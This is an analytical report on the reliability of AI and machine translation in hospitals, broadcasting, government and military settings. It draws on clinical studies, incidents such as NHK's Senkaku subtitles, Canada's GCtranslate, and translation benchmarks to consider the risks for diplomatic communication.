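For Spanish, large language models were roughly as good as professionals by 2024. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, had GPT-4o and professionals translate 20 sets of pediatric patient instructions. Three medical translators scored both versions under MQM on a 100-point scale. The averages differed by 1.6 points, well within the 5-point margin the researchers set for equivalence, and the translators preferred GPT-4o's version in 52 percent of ratings.

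*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 real instructions, and average scores ranged from 4.8 to 5.0. One reviewer gave one translation a 3 over the Spanish term for "concussion", which turned out to vary by region. The study did not compare the output with human translations. The team had also refined its prompt on other instructions from the same department, so a doctor who pastes text into a chatbot may get worse results. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out rare errors. If 3 percent of translations were unacceptable, a sample that size would have about a 5 percent chance of containing none.

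Results for other languages vary much more. For Haitian Creole, *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* found potentially significant errors in 33.3 percent of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3 percent of Google's and 8.3 percent of the professionals', according to Medical Xpress (2024). In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate for the translation* (2024), a study of urology materials, ChatGPT did considerably better than Google in Spanish but mistranslated 24.2 percent of Vietnamese sentences, compared with Google's 10.6 percent.

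A shortage of training text does not explain every gap. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate were both at least 90 percent accurate in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, which has plenty of text online, ChatGPT-4 was about 89 percent accurate and Google Translate 80 percent, according to the review *Beyond translation*. The review also reports potentially harmful errors in up to 6 percent of instruction sets.

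The clearest count of errors by both machine and human translators comes from Seattle Children's Hospital, where Martos and colleagues divided 34 instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. The hospital used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, partly because its informatics leaders feared that a language model might hallucinate. The results therefore do not measure how well LLMs translate. The table gives the share of texts with at least one clinically impactful error.

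| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The machine's Somali translations were close to useless, but professional translations also did surprisingly badly. Twenty of the 34 professional Chinese translations contained an error that a reviewer expected to affect care. This is partly because the scale is fairly strict. One translation turned "changes in sensation" after surgery into "changes in poetry", which was rated as impairing care, although it would probably just puzzle a patient. Other errors were plainly dangerous. One translation left out an instruction to take rescue medicine, and another told parents to check the position of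 a "test tube" instead of a feeding tube. The Spanish gap for whole instructions, eight against four, is too small to be statistically reliable.

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison between GPT-4o and professional translators. It covered 20 real instructions and six languages, with 42 reviewers who included linguists, clinicians and family caregivers. For overall quality in Armenian, GPT-4o averaged 2.4 and the professionals 3.6. GPT-4o also did badly in Somali and somewhat worse than the professionals in Arabic and Chinese. In Spanish and Bengali it did about as well as they did. The Bengali result surprised the researchers, who had expected a language with relatively little digital text to fare worse. A hospital would have to test each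 language it uses, because neither the number of speakers nor the amount of text reliably predicts translation quality.

Small studies can easily make a system look safe. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate together produced five. But each tool translated only four instructions into each language, and no harmful errors in 12 translations is compatible with a true rate of more than 20 percent.

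### Human editing of machine output

Brewster and colleagues also tested GPT-4o drafts corrected by a professional linguist. These edited versions matched or beat ordinary professional translations on overall quality in all six languages, scoring 3.9 against 3.6 in Armenian. Reviewers preferred them most often of the three options. Editing took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch.

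The Somali results were less reassuring, with the edited translations scoring below the professional ones on adequacy and fluency. The linguists spent 3.9 minutes editing a typical Somali draft, compared with 9 minutes for a Spanish one, although the Somali drafts were much worse. The Somali editors may have accepted too much of the machine output, or they may simply have worked faster than the Spanish editors. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

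### Newer models and less common languages

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their error rates probably overstate those of current models. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 documents in eight languages. Each model translated a document and then translated it back, and software scored how closely the result matched the original English in meaning. Tagalog and Haitian Creole together averaged 0.952 out of 1, and the high-resource languages averaged 0.948, a difference that was not statistically significant.

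This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the human ratings, because a whole document can score near 0.95 with one wrong dose, and no bilingual reviewer looked for errors or rated harm. The documents were cancer leaflets and vaccine information sheets, which are more polished than a doctor's hurried notes. In a separate comparison with professional translations, the low-resource languages scored significantly lower. The Tagalog versions also left 68 percent of the medical terms in English, which could reflect how Tagalog speakers talk about medicine or could confuse some patients.

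Two other 2026 studies did use human ratings, though on material for testing and training medical AI. In *HealMed* (2026), experts rated machine translations into eight languages 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy on average, with Swahili lowest, and changed 4.8 percent of the words. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) covers Tetun, a low-resource language spoken in Timor-Leste. On 100 documents, human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and an LLM's averaged 4.18. That gap is much smaller than the one for Somali in Seattle. Although the comparison is rough because the texts and reviewers differed, it fits the view that newer systems are narrowing the gap but have not closed it.

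### Spoken interpreting

Translating speech adds the risk of speech recognition errors. In *Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology*, Anisman, Pudik and colleagues (2026) staged mock visits to a nose clinic using the live translation in Apple's AirPods and Meta's glasses. In Spanish, the AirPods made clinically significant errors in 2 of 116 sentences and the glasses in 7. In Mandarin, the AirPods made 9 such errors in 91 sentences. One device missed the word "not", which reversed an instruction, and "liver disease" became "liberty disease". The rooms were quiet and the visits followed a script, so translation would probably be harder in a real clinic. The researchers timed a human interpreter but did not score the interpreter's accuracy.

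In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared an app with certified interpreters in scripted English–Spanish visits. The app nearly matched the interpreters on meaning (4.70 against 4.82), but its delivery was far less fluent (3.72 against 4.86). The usual worry about machine translation is the reverse, that it is fluent but inaccurate. The app's developers and testers belong to the same university. Reviewers may also have recognised the synthetic voice, which would have lowered the app's scores if it affected them at all.

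The gap between machine and human translation was much wider in Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*. A researcher read 14 passages of real doctors' speech, including every "um" and "ah", into Google Translate's voice mode for translation into six languages. Interpreters translated recordings of the same passages. Of the app's translations, 33.3 percent were clinically wrong, compared with 4.8 percent of the interpreters'. The preprint, *There's not an APP for That* (2026), gives the counts by language. The app got 2 of 14 passages clinically wrong in Spanish and 8 of 14 in Burmese. Three of the interpreters' four clinically wrong translations were in Amharic.

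The study's design could have inflated this gap. One researcher checked the app's versions and another checked the interpreters', and the clinician who judged harm saw only the passages they had marked as wrong. If the researcher checking the app was stricter, the app would look worse than it was. The passages also averaged 78.5 words, so there were many chances for an error in each one.

Part of the problem may be the product clinics use. Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, transcribed 20 real consultations in Taiwan. Medical interpreters gave GPT-4o a median of 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and Google Translate and the captioning app UD Talk a median of 2 each. The scores cover only 40 of 2,450 exchanges, which an investigator picked after excluding those on which all three tools agreed,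 so they are not error rates. GPT-4o also received labels showing who was speaking and in what kind of clinic.

Errors by human interpreters can also end up in the patient's medical record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI tools that listen to a visit and write the doctor's notes. Of 20 interpreter errors in simulated visits, one tool copied 11 into the notes and the other copied 12. Of the 10 errors that misstated the patient's words, one tool copied 8 and the other copied all 10. A doctor who later checks the notes to settle a misunderstanding would find a copied error recorded as fact.

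### The US rule on human review

In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The regulation covers health programmes that receive federal money. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language (45 CFR 92.201(c)(3)). Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

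The requirement was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, on 26 July 2026. The 2025 executive order that made English the official language did not repeal it. Removing it would normally take a rulemaking with public comment, so it probably still applies in late 2026, though a hospital should check the current text.

HHS justified the rule with a review of earlier studies. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, the department concluded that all of them had found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". That conclusion still holds for the Somali and Armenian results, but no longer for Spanish, where the best systems now perform about as well as professionals.

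HHS later told providers that the review of a translation should happen "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. This seems to allow a patient to go home with an unreviewed translation and receive a correction later, perhaps after taking the first wrong dose. In a live conversation, nobody can review the translation before the patient hears it.

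A strict rule also has a drawback, because the alternative is often no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. An unreviewed machine translation is probably better than a page of English for a Spanish speaker, but it may be worse for a Somali speaker. A patient who knows to ask for help with a page they cannot read may follow a wrong instruction in their own language.

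### What carries over to diplomacy

Of the hospital findings, the differences between languages apply most directly to other settings. A government cannot assume that a system with good results in Spanish is safe for messages between, say, Armenian and Azerbaijani officials. Almost all the hospital studies tested translation from or into English, and of those with human ratings, only the one in Taiwan tested a language pair without English.

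Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. In Seattle, 7 percent of Spanish sections contained errors, but 24 percent of whole instructions did, and the median instruction had only 243 words. A long diplomatic note, or weeks of messages, would give a system many more chances to make a critical error.

Fluency also hides errors in medical translation, but not always. The Seattle system's Somali translations scored 2.08 for fluency, so many of the bad ones would have looked bad to a Somali reader. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough that readers trust it, and it then mistakenly writes "keep taking" in an otherwise correct page.

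In the Taiwan study, Google Translate and UD Talk produced identical Japanese for 87 percent of the exchanges, because UD Talk relies mainly on Google's technology for its translations. Two governments' separate tools might show similar agreement if they share a supplier.

These error rates do not transfer to diplomacy. Of the 34 Seattle instructions, 27 came from templates, which repeat standard phrases. Diplomatic notes also use standard phrases, but the sentence that matters in a crisis is likely to be new. Medical severity scores also leave out much of what matters between states, including tone. A translation that made a doctor sound accusing could still get the best possible severity score if the doses were right. A flat synthetic voice also does less damage in a nose clinic than in a negotiation.

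Patients and doctors also want to understand each other. A doctor has no reason to be vague on purpose, whereas a government may choose an ambiguous phrase deliberately. A patient who finds an instruction odd can call the hospital, but a rival government may assume the worst about an odd phrase, or avoid asking because the question would reveal what it is worried about.

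## Errors in systems used by governments, broadcasters and armed forces

Some mistranslations, such as an incorrect dose, are wrong no matter who wrote the original. In official communication, the right word can also depend on who is speaking. Disputed place names are the clearest examples.

### The Senkaku subtitles

Japan controls the Senkaku Islands in the East China Sea as part of Okinawa Prefecture, and China claims them as the Diaoyu Islands. On 10 February 2025 Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, reported in English on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. According to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an employee noticed that the report's Chinese subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". NHK ended its multilingual subtitles the same day. Its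 president, Nobuo Inaba, blamed "unstable translations" and said NHK urgently needed to develop its own AI translation system.

NHK's multilingual subtitle service had run since 2020. According to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), NHK produced English subtitles from the audio of its live broadcasts, and Google's AI then translated them into ten other languages (nine in The Japan News' count) in real time. That left almost no chance to check the Chinese subtitles before viewers saw them.

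Neither government would write "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", which combines China's name for the islands with Japan's claim to them. The translation was correct in the sense that a Chinese viewer would have known which islands it meant, and the rest of the subtitle kept Japan's position. Translators routinely use their readers' name for a place. They change "Deutschland" to "Germany", for example, and nobody takes this as a concession by the German government.

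For a disputed territory, though, the choice of name expresses a stance. The Japanese name can be written in Chinese as 尖阁诸岛, and NHK would expect a human translator to use that form. But "Diaoyu" is far more common in Chinese text, and translation systems tend to produce probable wording. A system given only the sentence "Japan controls the Senkaku Islands" also lacks the context that a Japanese public broadcaster is speaking.

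The table shows what happens if a system always picks the name its readers use. The table includes Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims as Takeshima.

| Speaker | Readers | Speaker's name | Readers' usual name | What the translation wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese official | Chinese | Senkaku | Diaoyu | Japan has adopted China's name |
| Chinese official | Japanese | Diaoyu | Senkaku | China has adopted Japan's name |
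| South Korean official | Japanese | Dokdo | Takeshima | South Korea has adopted Japan's name |
| Japanese official | South Korean | Takeshima | Dokdo | Japan has adopted South Korea's name |

The error always favours the reader, so in an exchange each side would appear to the other to be giving way. Neither would have much reason to complain about the translation it received.

A glossary, meaning a list of fixed translations that overrides the system's output, could have prevented NHK's error. But a rule that banned "Diaoyu" altogether would create new errors. NHK was reporting China's reaction, and if a Chinese spokesperson says "Diaoyu", a Chinese subtitle quoting the spokesperson should use that name. The right name therefore depends on whose words the broadcaster is reporting.

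A human caused a worse incident at NHK six months earlier, in August 2024, when a Chinese newscaster departed from his script on its Chinese-language news and said that the islands were Chinese territory. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he was an outside contractor, that NHK ended his contract two days later and that Inaba apologised at a meeting of the ruling party. The communications ministry issued a formal warning the following month, finding that the broadcast conflicted with NHK's own programme standards and with the Broadcasting Act (*NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc*, 2024).

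The human did more damage in this comparison, because the newscaster openly asserted Chinese sovereignty, while the software only used a Chinese name for the islands in a sentence that placed them in Japan. But NHK could solve the first problem by dismissing the newscaster, whereas the subtitle system might have produced the wrong name again in any later broadcast.

### Dokdo, Takeshima and kimchi

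In April 2026 Seo Kyung-duk, a South Korean professor who campaigns on issues like this, complained that Google Translate turns "Dokdo" into "Takeshima" in Japanese. The Asia Business Daily's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?* contrasts this with a Netflix subtitle that spelled out the Korean name in Japanese characters.

Whether Google's choice is an error depends on what the user wants. A Japanese student who wants to know which place the Korean name refers to needs the answer "Takeshima". The South Korean government needs a translation that keeps "Dokdo". In August 2026 it protested against a Japanese defence paper that claimed the islets. *MOFA Spokesperson's Commentary on "Defense of Japan 2026"* (2026) calls Dokdo "clearly an integral part of the ROK territory". If a Japanese reader translated this statement with a tool that wrote "Takeshima", the protest would still be clear,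 but the South Korean foreign ministry would appear to use Japan's name while rejecting Japan's claim.

*Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy*, another entry in the OECD's incident database, describes the translation as misinformation that harms communities. The summary is AI-generated, and this description seems too strong for a name that Japanese people ordinarily use.

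Map companies have the same problem and often solve it by showing different names to different users. In The Asia Business Daily's *Google Labels Dokdo as "Liancourt Rocks" in 42 Countries*, Seo reports that Google Maps shows "Dokdo" in South Korea, "Takeshima" in Japan and "Liancourt Rocks" in the 42 other countries where his followers checked. The flight-tracking app FlightRadar24 also switches between the Korean and Japanese names. This policy is reasonable for a map, where the company chooses its own labels, but poor for a translation, where the words are attributed to someone else. A neutral name does not settle the matter either, since Seo also counts "Liancourt Rocks" as an error.

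Seo also objected that Google Translate renders "kimchi" in Chinese as "paocai", the name of a Chinese pickled vegetable dish. South Korea's government adopted "xinqi" as its official Chinese word for kimchi only in 2021 and had previously accepted "paocai". Most Chinese text about kimchi therefore uses the older word. When a government changes an official term, a system trained on existing text will probably keep using the old one unless somebody corrects it.

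### Xi Jinping's name in Myanmar

The most embarrassing of these incidents, though probably the least dangerous, occurred when the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar in January 2020. The official Facebook page of Myanmar's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, posted about the visit in Burmese, and Facebook's automatic English translation rendered Xi's name as "Mr Shithole".

Facebook apologised and blamed a technical problem. Its system had no entry for Xi's name in Burmese and guessed at a translation. Similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi" produced the same result when the company tested them. A person's name has no meaning to translate, but a system that does not recognise it as a name may substitute the closest ordinary word. Facebook's mistranslation of a morning greeting, which led to an arrest in the West Bank in 2017, may also have started with an unfamiliar word.

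No reader would have believed that Aung San Suu Kyi's office wrote this insult about a guest, so it was obviously a software error, like the "anti-tank missile" in the Armenian hospital instructions. If the system had instead replaced Xi's name with another Chinese official's, readers might have believed it.

This incident is the closest of those here to diplomatic communication, because the posts were official statements about a state visit. But the posts were public, and Facebook translated them for anyone who read the page in English. Neither government had chosen the software to communicate with the other.

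### Canada's GCtranslate

The Canadian government has used machine translation on a much larger scale. It has used the technology since about 1977, starting with weather alerts. Its current tool, GCtranslate, translates between the country's two official languages, English and French.

Public servants had already started using free translation websites. In *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (May 2025), Reevely and Hemmadi reported that the use of these sites on potentially sensitive material had alarmed the Translation Bureau, the government's translation service. Zepporah Toh, an official who worked on the tool, says in a talk, *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (Canada School of Public Service, 2026), that staff were tired of waiting days or weeks for a translation. She adds that the free websites miss features specific to Canadian French.

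The Bureau trained GCtranslate on its own translators' work and launched it in one department in June 2025. Government-wide deployment began on 30 April 2026 and should finish by March 2027. By June 2026 the tool had translated more than 300 million words, or over 800,000 pages, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

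In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported a large number of errors in the tool's "first six months of existence". That period fits the government-wide deployment, but the tool itself was almost a year and a half old by then. A large number of errors is also expected at this volume. If only one page in a thousand contained a serious error, 800 of the first 800,000 pages would contain one. Judging the tool requires its error rate and a comparison with human translators on the same kinds of text.

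Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a presentation for staff, reports a user satisfaction rate above 90 percent, but the government's figures do not include a measure of faithfulness. Satisfaction is a poor guide to faithfulness because a user who reads little French can judge how fast a translation arrived but not whether it is right. The translators' union says that more than 90 percent of federal translation is from English into French, so many users probably cannot judge the translations they receive.

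One error in the presentation is "bin" translated as "poubelle", a rubbish bin. The slide gives no context, but the writer presumably meant another kind of bin, such as a storage container. Like "buscar" for the Kansas trooper's "search", "poubelle" would be a correct translation in a different sentence.

The presentation also explains how staff can judge whether a document is too risky for AI translation alone. They should consider whether an error could damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or lawsuits, endanger anyone's health or safety, or violate the law on official languages. Legislation, Cabinet papers, contracts, speeches and news releases are considered too risky. Informal emails, Teams messages, and internal meeting invitations and minutes are considered suitable. In *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, the Translation Bureau advises having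 a professional review or redo any translation in which an error could do such harm.

This test is sensible because it depends on the consequences of an error rather than on how difficult the text looks. A one-line warning to a foreign navy would clearly fail it, even though the warning is easy to translate.

Staff must also review every machine translation carefully, but it is doubtful that they do. During the first phase, about 800 people a day used the tool to translate a million words, or 1,250 words each. Comparing that much text with the original would take a bilingual person much of an hour, and someone who is not bilingual could not do it. Toh says that much of this text would never have gone to the Bureau, so for many documents the realistic alternative was a free website rather than a professional translator.

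She also says that the team did not have time to complete all of the government's usual approval steps, and asks whether they are all necessary. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* provides for the tool on all supported government devices once a department adopts it. People will use it for more than translating meeting invitations, for which fewer approval steps may be reasonable.

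The supply of human reviewers is shrinking. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that Canada's Translation Bureau plans to shed 339 positions over five years by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau cites falling demand as departments turn to free websites and AI tools. The union says that French speakers will get worse services. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but Kelly Burke, the official languages commissioner, has no such interest and also says that a qualified professional needs to be involved to avoid errors.

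GCtranslate provides little direct evidence about diplomacy. It covers one pair of closely related languages with an unusually large archive of professional translations, so its error rate is probably lower than a foreign ministry would get between Korean and Arabic, for example. It also excludes secret documents, so even a full list of its errors would leave out any in the most sensitive messages.

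### Military devices from Bosnia to Afghanistan

Armed forces have wanted portable translators for decades, mainly to help soldiers talk to civilians or read captured documents. US forces tried machine translation in Bosnia in the 1990s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes an assessment that the results were "unreliable" and "in the worst cases fatally flawed". "Fatally flawed" is a figure of speech, so the quote doesn't show that a translation killed anyone. The software also worked so differently from today's that its failures are weak evidence about current systems.

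The Phraselator, which US forces carried in Afghanistan and Iraq, used recordings of human translators instead of machine translation. A soldier spoke one of a fixed set of English phrases, and the device recognised it and played the matching recording in the local language. The translations were therefore as good as the translators who made them, but the device could still pick the wrong phrase. It also could not translate the answer, so soldiers had to ask questions that people could answer by nodding or pointing.

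The Phraselator also made conversation awkward. The Foreign Policy Research Institute cites trials in Nepal in which the device hindered human contact between the speakers. Better translation might not fix this, since a civilian facing an armed stranger may care as much about the person as the words.

From 2006 DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded two-way speech translation devices under its TRANSTAC programme. A soldier spoke English, and the device translated the words into spoken Iraqi Arabic, then translated the reply into English. Later versions covered Dari and Pashto, two languages of Afghanistan, and by 2010 some ran on smartphones.

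The US standards agency, NIST, tested these devices in acted conversations between military personnel and native speakers. For one measure, concept transfer, judges divided each utterance into small units of meaning and marked whether each unit was translated correctly. NIST reported the result as odds, the ratio of correctly translated units to errors.

The question "How many men came to your house last night?" has five units: "how many", "men", "came", "your house" and "last night". If the device loses only "last night", the odds are 4 to 1, for four units kept and one lost. A correct paraphrase does not lower the odds, which makes this a fairer measure than BLEU.

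But the odds are also 4 to 1 if the device loses only "men", a mistake with different consequences. The answer might then include the children. If the device loses "last night" instead, a family could truthfully report six visitors over the past month, and a patrol might set out to look for six men who were never there together.

### What armed forces use now

NATO introduced AI translation between English and French on a limited basis in September 2023 and planned to add other languages, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The NATO department responsible acknowledged that AI cannot handle the "political or historical context" of a text. The Senkaku subtitles exposed the same weakness, and an alliance of 32 countries uses many politically sensitive terms.

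The US Army has offered companies a contract to develop translation software for less common Indo-Pacific languages. The Defense Department has also announced that AI is reaching every desktop in the Pentagon and at US bases around the world. The announcement concerns access to AI in general, but general AI tools can translate, so some personnel are probably using them to do so. Britain has promised to spend at least 10 percent of a defence budget on new technologies, including AI, but this is even weaker evidence of AI translation.

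These statements describe purchases and plans and give no error rates. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article suggests how little error data is public. It argues that AI translation is unfit for war but cites no armed force's own test of a current system, though such a test could have strengthened the argument. It relies instead on civilian research and the old verdict from Bosnia.

The article cites a 34 percent failure rate for "even the most sophisticated AI models" in maintaining context across translations, which it attributes to MIT Technology Review. It does not specify which models or languages this covers, or what counts as a failure. The figure is unremarkable if a failure can be one unclear pronoun in a long document, but it conflicts with the hospital results for languages such as Spanish if it means that a third of military messages would mislead their readers.

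### Too few linguists

The case for military machine translation rests partly on a shortage of personnel who speak foreign languages. In 2016 fewer than 500 members of the British armed forces had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. US guidelines call for at least 80 percent of special operations personnel to have some foreign language ability, but in 2023 only three of the Army's eight active-duty special operations formations met that target.

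The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants governments to train more linguists instead of buying software. Training would help, but it takes years, and the institute's own article shows that it is only part of the problem. In the article, a US Army Arabic linguist who served in Iraq said that half of his team were Korean specialists and that many linguists fail their annual recertification tests. A unit that needs to question a villager in Pashto today may have no suitable linguist and have to rely on software or gestures.

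Hiring local interpreters is faster, but commanders often distrust them. American officers in Iraq were warned that their interpreters might have an "agenda", and some interpreters in Vietnam had altered what they translated. Local interpreters also risk being killed for helping a foreign army. Software has the real advantage of having no family or employer to influence its translations. However, it may be biased in other ways, and a soldier who cannot read the local language cannot detect that bias either.

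Another argument for software is that an army can intercept or capture far more text than its linguists could read. A machine can go through all of it and pick out the documents a linguist should see. Even the Foreign Policy Research Institute accepts AI for low-stakes work such as summarising documents. The main danger in this use is an omission, because nobody will look again at an important message that the software made seem routine.

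### Objections from the critics

The most convincing objection concerns words whose translation depends on context. English uses "landing" for both aircraft and boats, but Arabic uses *hubut* for aircraft and *inzal* for boats. *Inzal* also means putting troops ashore, as in the Normandy landings. If a government sends the message "We have observed the landing near the border," a translator into Arabic must decide whether an aircraft touched down or troops arrived. A human translator who was unsure could ask, but software normally picks one meaning without indicating that the original was ambiguous.

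Other objections are weaker. The article claims that Uzbek "wholly" lacks military terminology. This can hardly be literally true, since Uzbekistan has an army, but there may be little translated military text for a system to learn from. It also argues that Korean is hard for AI because the verb comes at the end of the sentence. Word order was a serious obstacle for older software, but a modern system reads the whole sentence before translating it. It remains a problem mainly in live speech, where both humans and machines translating into English have to wait for the verb or guess it.

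The article also argues that correcting machine drafts by hand is too slow for a military campaign, because a draft may need up to three corrections per sentence. But translating from scratch normally takes even longer, as Brewster and colleagues found with hospital instructions. If there is no time to edit a draft, a fully human translation is not possible either, unless a linguist is already present.

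The article is unclear about the European Union's practice. It says that the EU publishes AI-translated press releases without human supervision, but also that people edit its AI translations, which may both be true of different documents. Canada, by contrast, lists news releases among the texts too risky to leave to AI.

The article's best examples of human skill involve reading behaviour and explaining customs more than translation. One Israeli interrogator decided that a suspect was sincere because of a hand gesture, which a text translator would never see. In Iran, a polite shopkeeper may call the goods "worthless" and still expect payment. A good military linguist would warn a soldier to pay, but an interpreter bound by the Florida court's code could not, because it forbids explanations. Armies often want a cultural adviser as well as an interpreter, and software that is good at one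 job may be bad at the other.

Israel is the article's example of an army that has changed its mind. In a 2025 interview, the head of the Intelligence Corps' language school said that the war in Gaza had shown it was wrong to believe technology could replace people in language work, and that the army planned to recruit more of them. His view deserves some weight, because Israel's military intelligence is technically advanced and had recent wartime experience. But the head of a language school has an obvious interest in training more linguists, and he gave no examples or error rates. He was also talking about intelligence work, which involves understanding the slang, code words and half-finished sentences of people who do not know that anyone is listening, whereas the author of a diplomatic note is trying to be understood.

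### Messages between states

None of the incidents in this section involved a private message between governments. NHK was addressing television viewers, Seo complained about a public website, Facebook was translating public posts, and GCtranslate serves public servants within one country.

This is not evidence that private messages are translated more accurately. A foreign ministry that misread a note because of its translation software would have reason to keep quiet, since admitting the error would embarrass it and reveal which tools it uses. The government that sent the note might never learn that a translation error caused the strange reply.

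Errors in private communications are also much harder to catch. An NHK employee who could read Chinese saw the subtitles, and thousands of people could read both the Burmese posts and the English translation. A confidential note may have only a few readers, and if they all rely on the same translation, none of them will know what the original said.

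## How AI changes political and diplomatic language

Researchers outside government can study speeches, press conferences and parliamentary debates, but not confidential notes between governments. Many of these public texts come with a professional translation that researchers can compare with a machine's. A translation of such a text can get every fact right and still make a request sound like a demand, or a critic sound like a supporter. Most studies of these changes tested older or smaller models, and results for the newest models so far come mainly from ordinary text.

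### Ordinary text

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition among 60 systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall and won 14 language pairs. Professional annotators also scored human translations of the same texts, on the same terms as the systems' output. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

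The organisers made the test hard by using software to predict how difficult each document would be to translate, then keeping the most difficult news articles, social media posts and speech transcripts. Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because the transcripts contained errors. Fiction was the easiest, but the organisers had not filtered it for difficulty. They chose kinds of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how well the systems would translate a diplomatic note.

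*Hy-MT3* gives scores for newer models on 20 language pairs from the 2026 test set. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.5 out of 100, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.1. Microsoft Translator, a conventional translation service, scored 66.5. An agency that bought such a service a few years ago may be using something much worse than the best models.

The order at the top is less trustworthy, because LLM judges assigned these scores. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came first with 92.6, was also one of the two judges. Under a different judge, made by OpenAI, its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 3.1 points to 1.7. Automatic scores were also misleading in 2025. They ranked an earlier system from Hy-MT3's family, Hunyuan, first in all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have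 people judge every system that was not obviously broken, but to include fewer proprietary models.

The scores for less common languages are surprisingly good. On a public test set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 for translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages, no worse than its score for better-resourced ones. Microsoft Translator scored 89.1 for the better-resourced languages but 79.4 for the lower-resource ones. Claude also scored 92.8 on language pairs that included neither English nor Chinese, which matters for governments that would otherwise have to communicate through English. These results suggest that the best models have narrowed the gap that hospital studies found for Somali and Armenian. However, the test set dates from 2022, so the models may have seen its translations during training, and the judges may miss errors in languages they handle poorly.

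### Why an error rate depends on the test sentences

An average score does not show how many translations contain a mistake. *Hy-MT3* reports that its predecessor made at least one accuracy error in 56.0 percent of 5,000 real-world samples, and an omission or addition in 21.2 percent. The new model reduced omissions and additions by 74 percent, which would leave them in about 5.5 percent of samples. Both models are much smaller than GPT or Claude, and the count includes both trivial and critical errors. Even so, 5.5 percent is a lot when omitting one word, such as "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning.

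Rates from hallucination benchmarks are harder to interpret because benchmark designers often look for inputs that make systems fail. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a "challenge set" on hallucination, refusals to translate and unwanted extra text in the 2026 conference programme. A challenge set is useful for comparing systems or finding weaknesses, but its failure rate is not the rate a user would see.

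Suppose researchers run four systems on a million ordinary sentences, and each system hallucinates on 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent. The researchers then build a benchmark from every sentence on which at least one system failed. If no two systems failed on the same sentence, the benchmark has 4,000 sentences and each system fails on 25 percent of them. If the failures overlap, the benchmark is smaller and the percentage is higher. Systems that rarely hallucinate in everyday use can therefore have hallucination rates of 30 or 50 percent on such a benchmark.

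### "Must" at the United Nations

The study closest to diplomacy covers 16 speeches given in Chinese at the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023. According to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study*, researchers from Hong Kong and Chongqing compared the official English interpretations with translations by GPT-4o. The prompt included the speaker's position, the year, the audience and the general political background.

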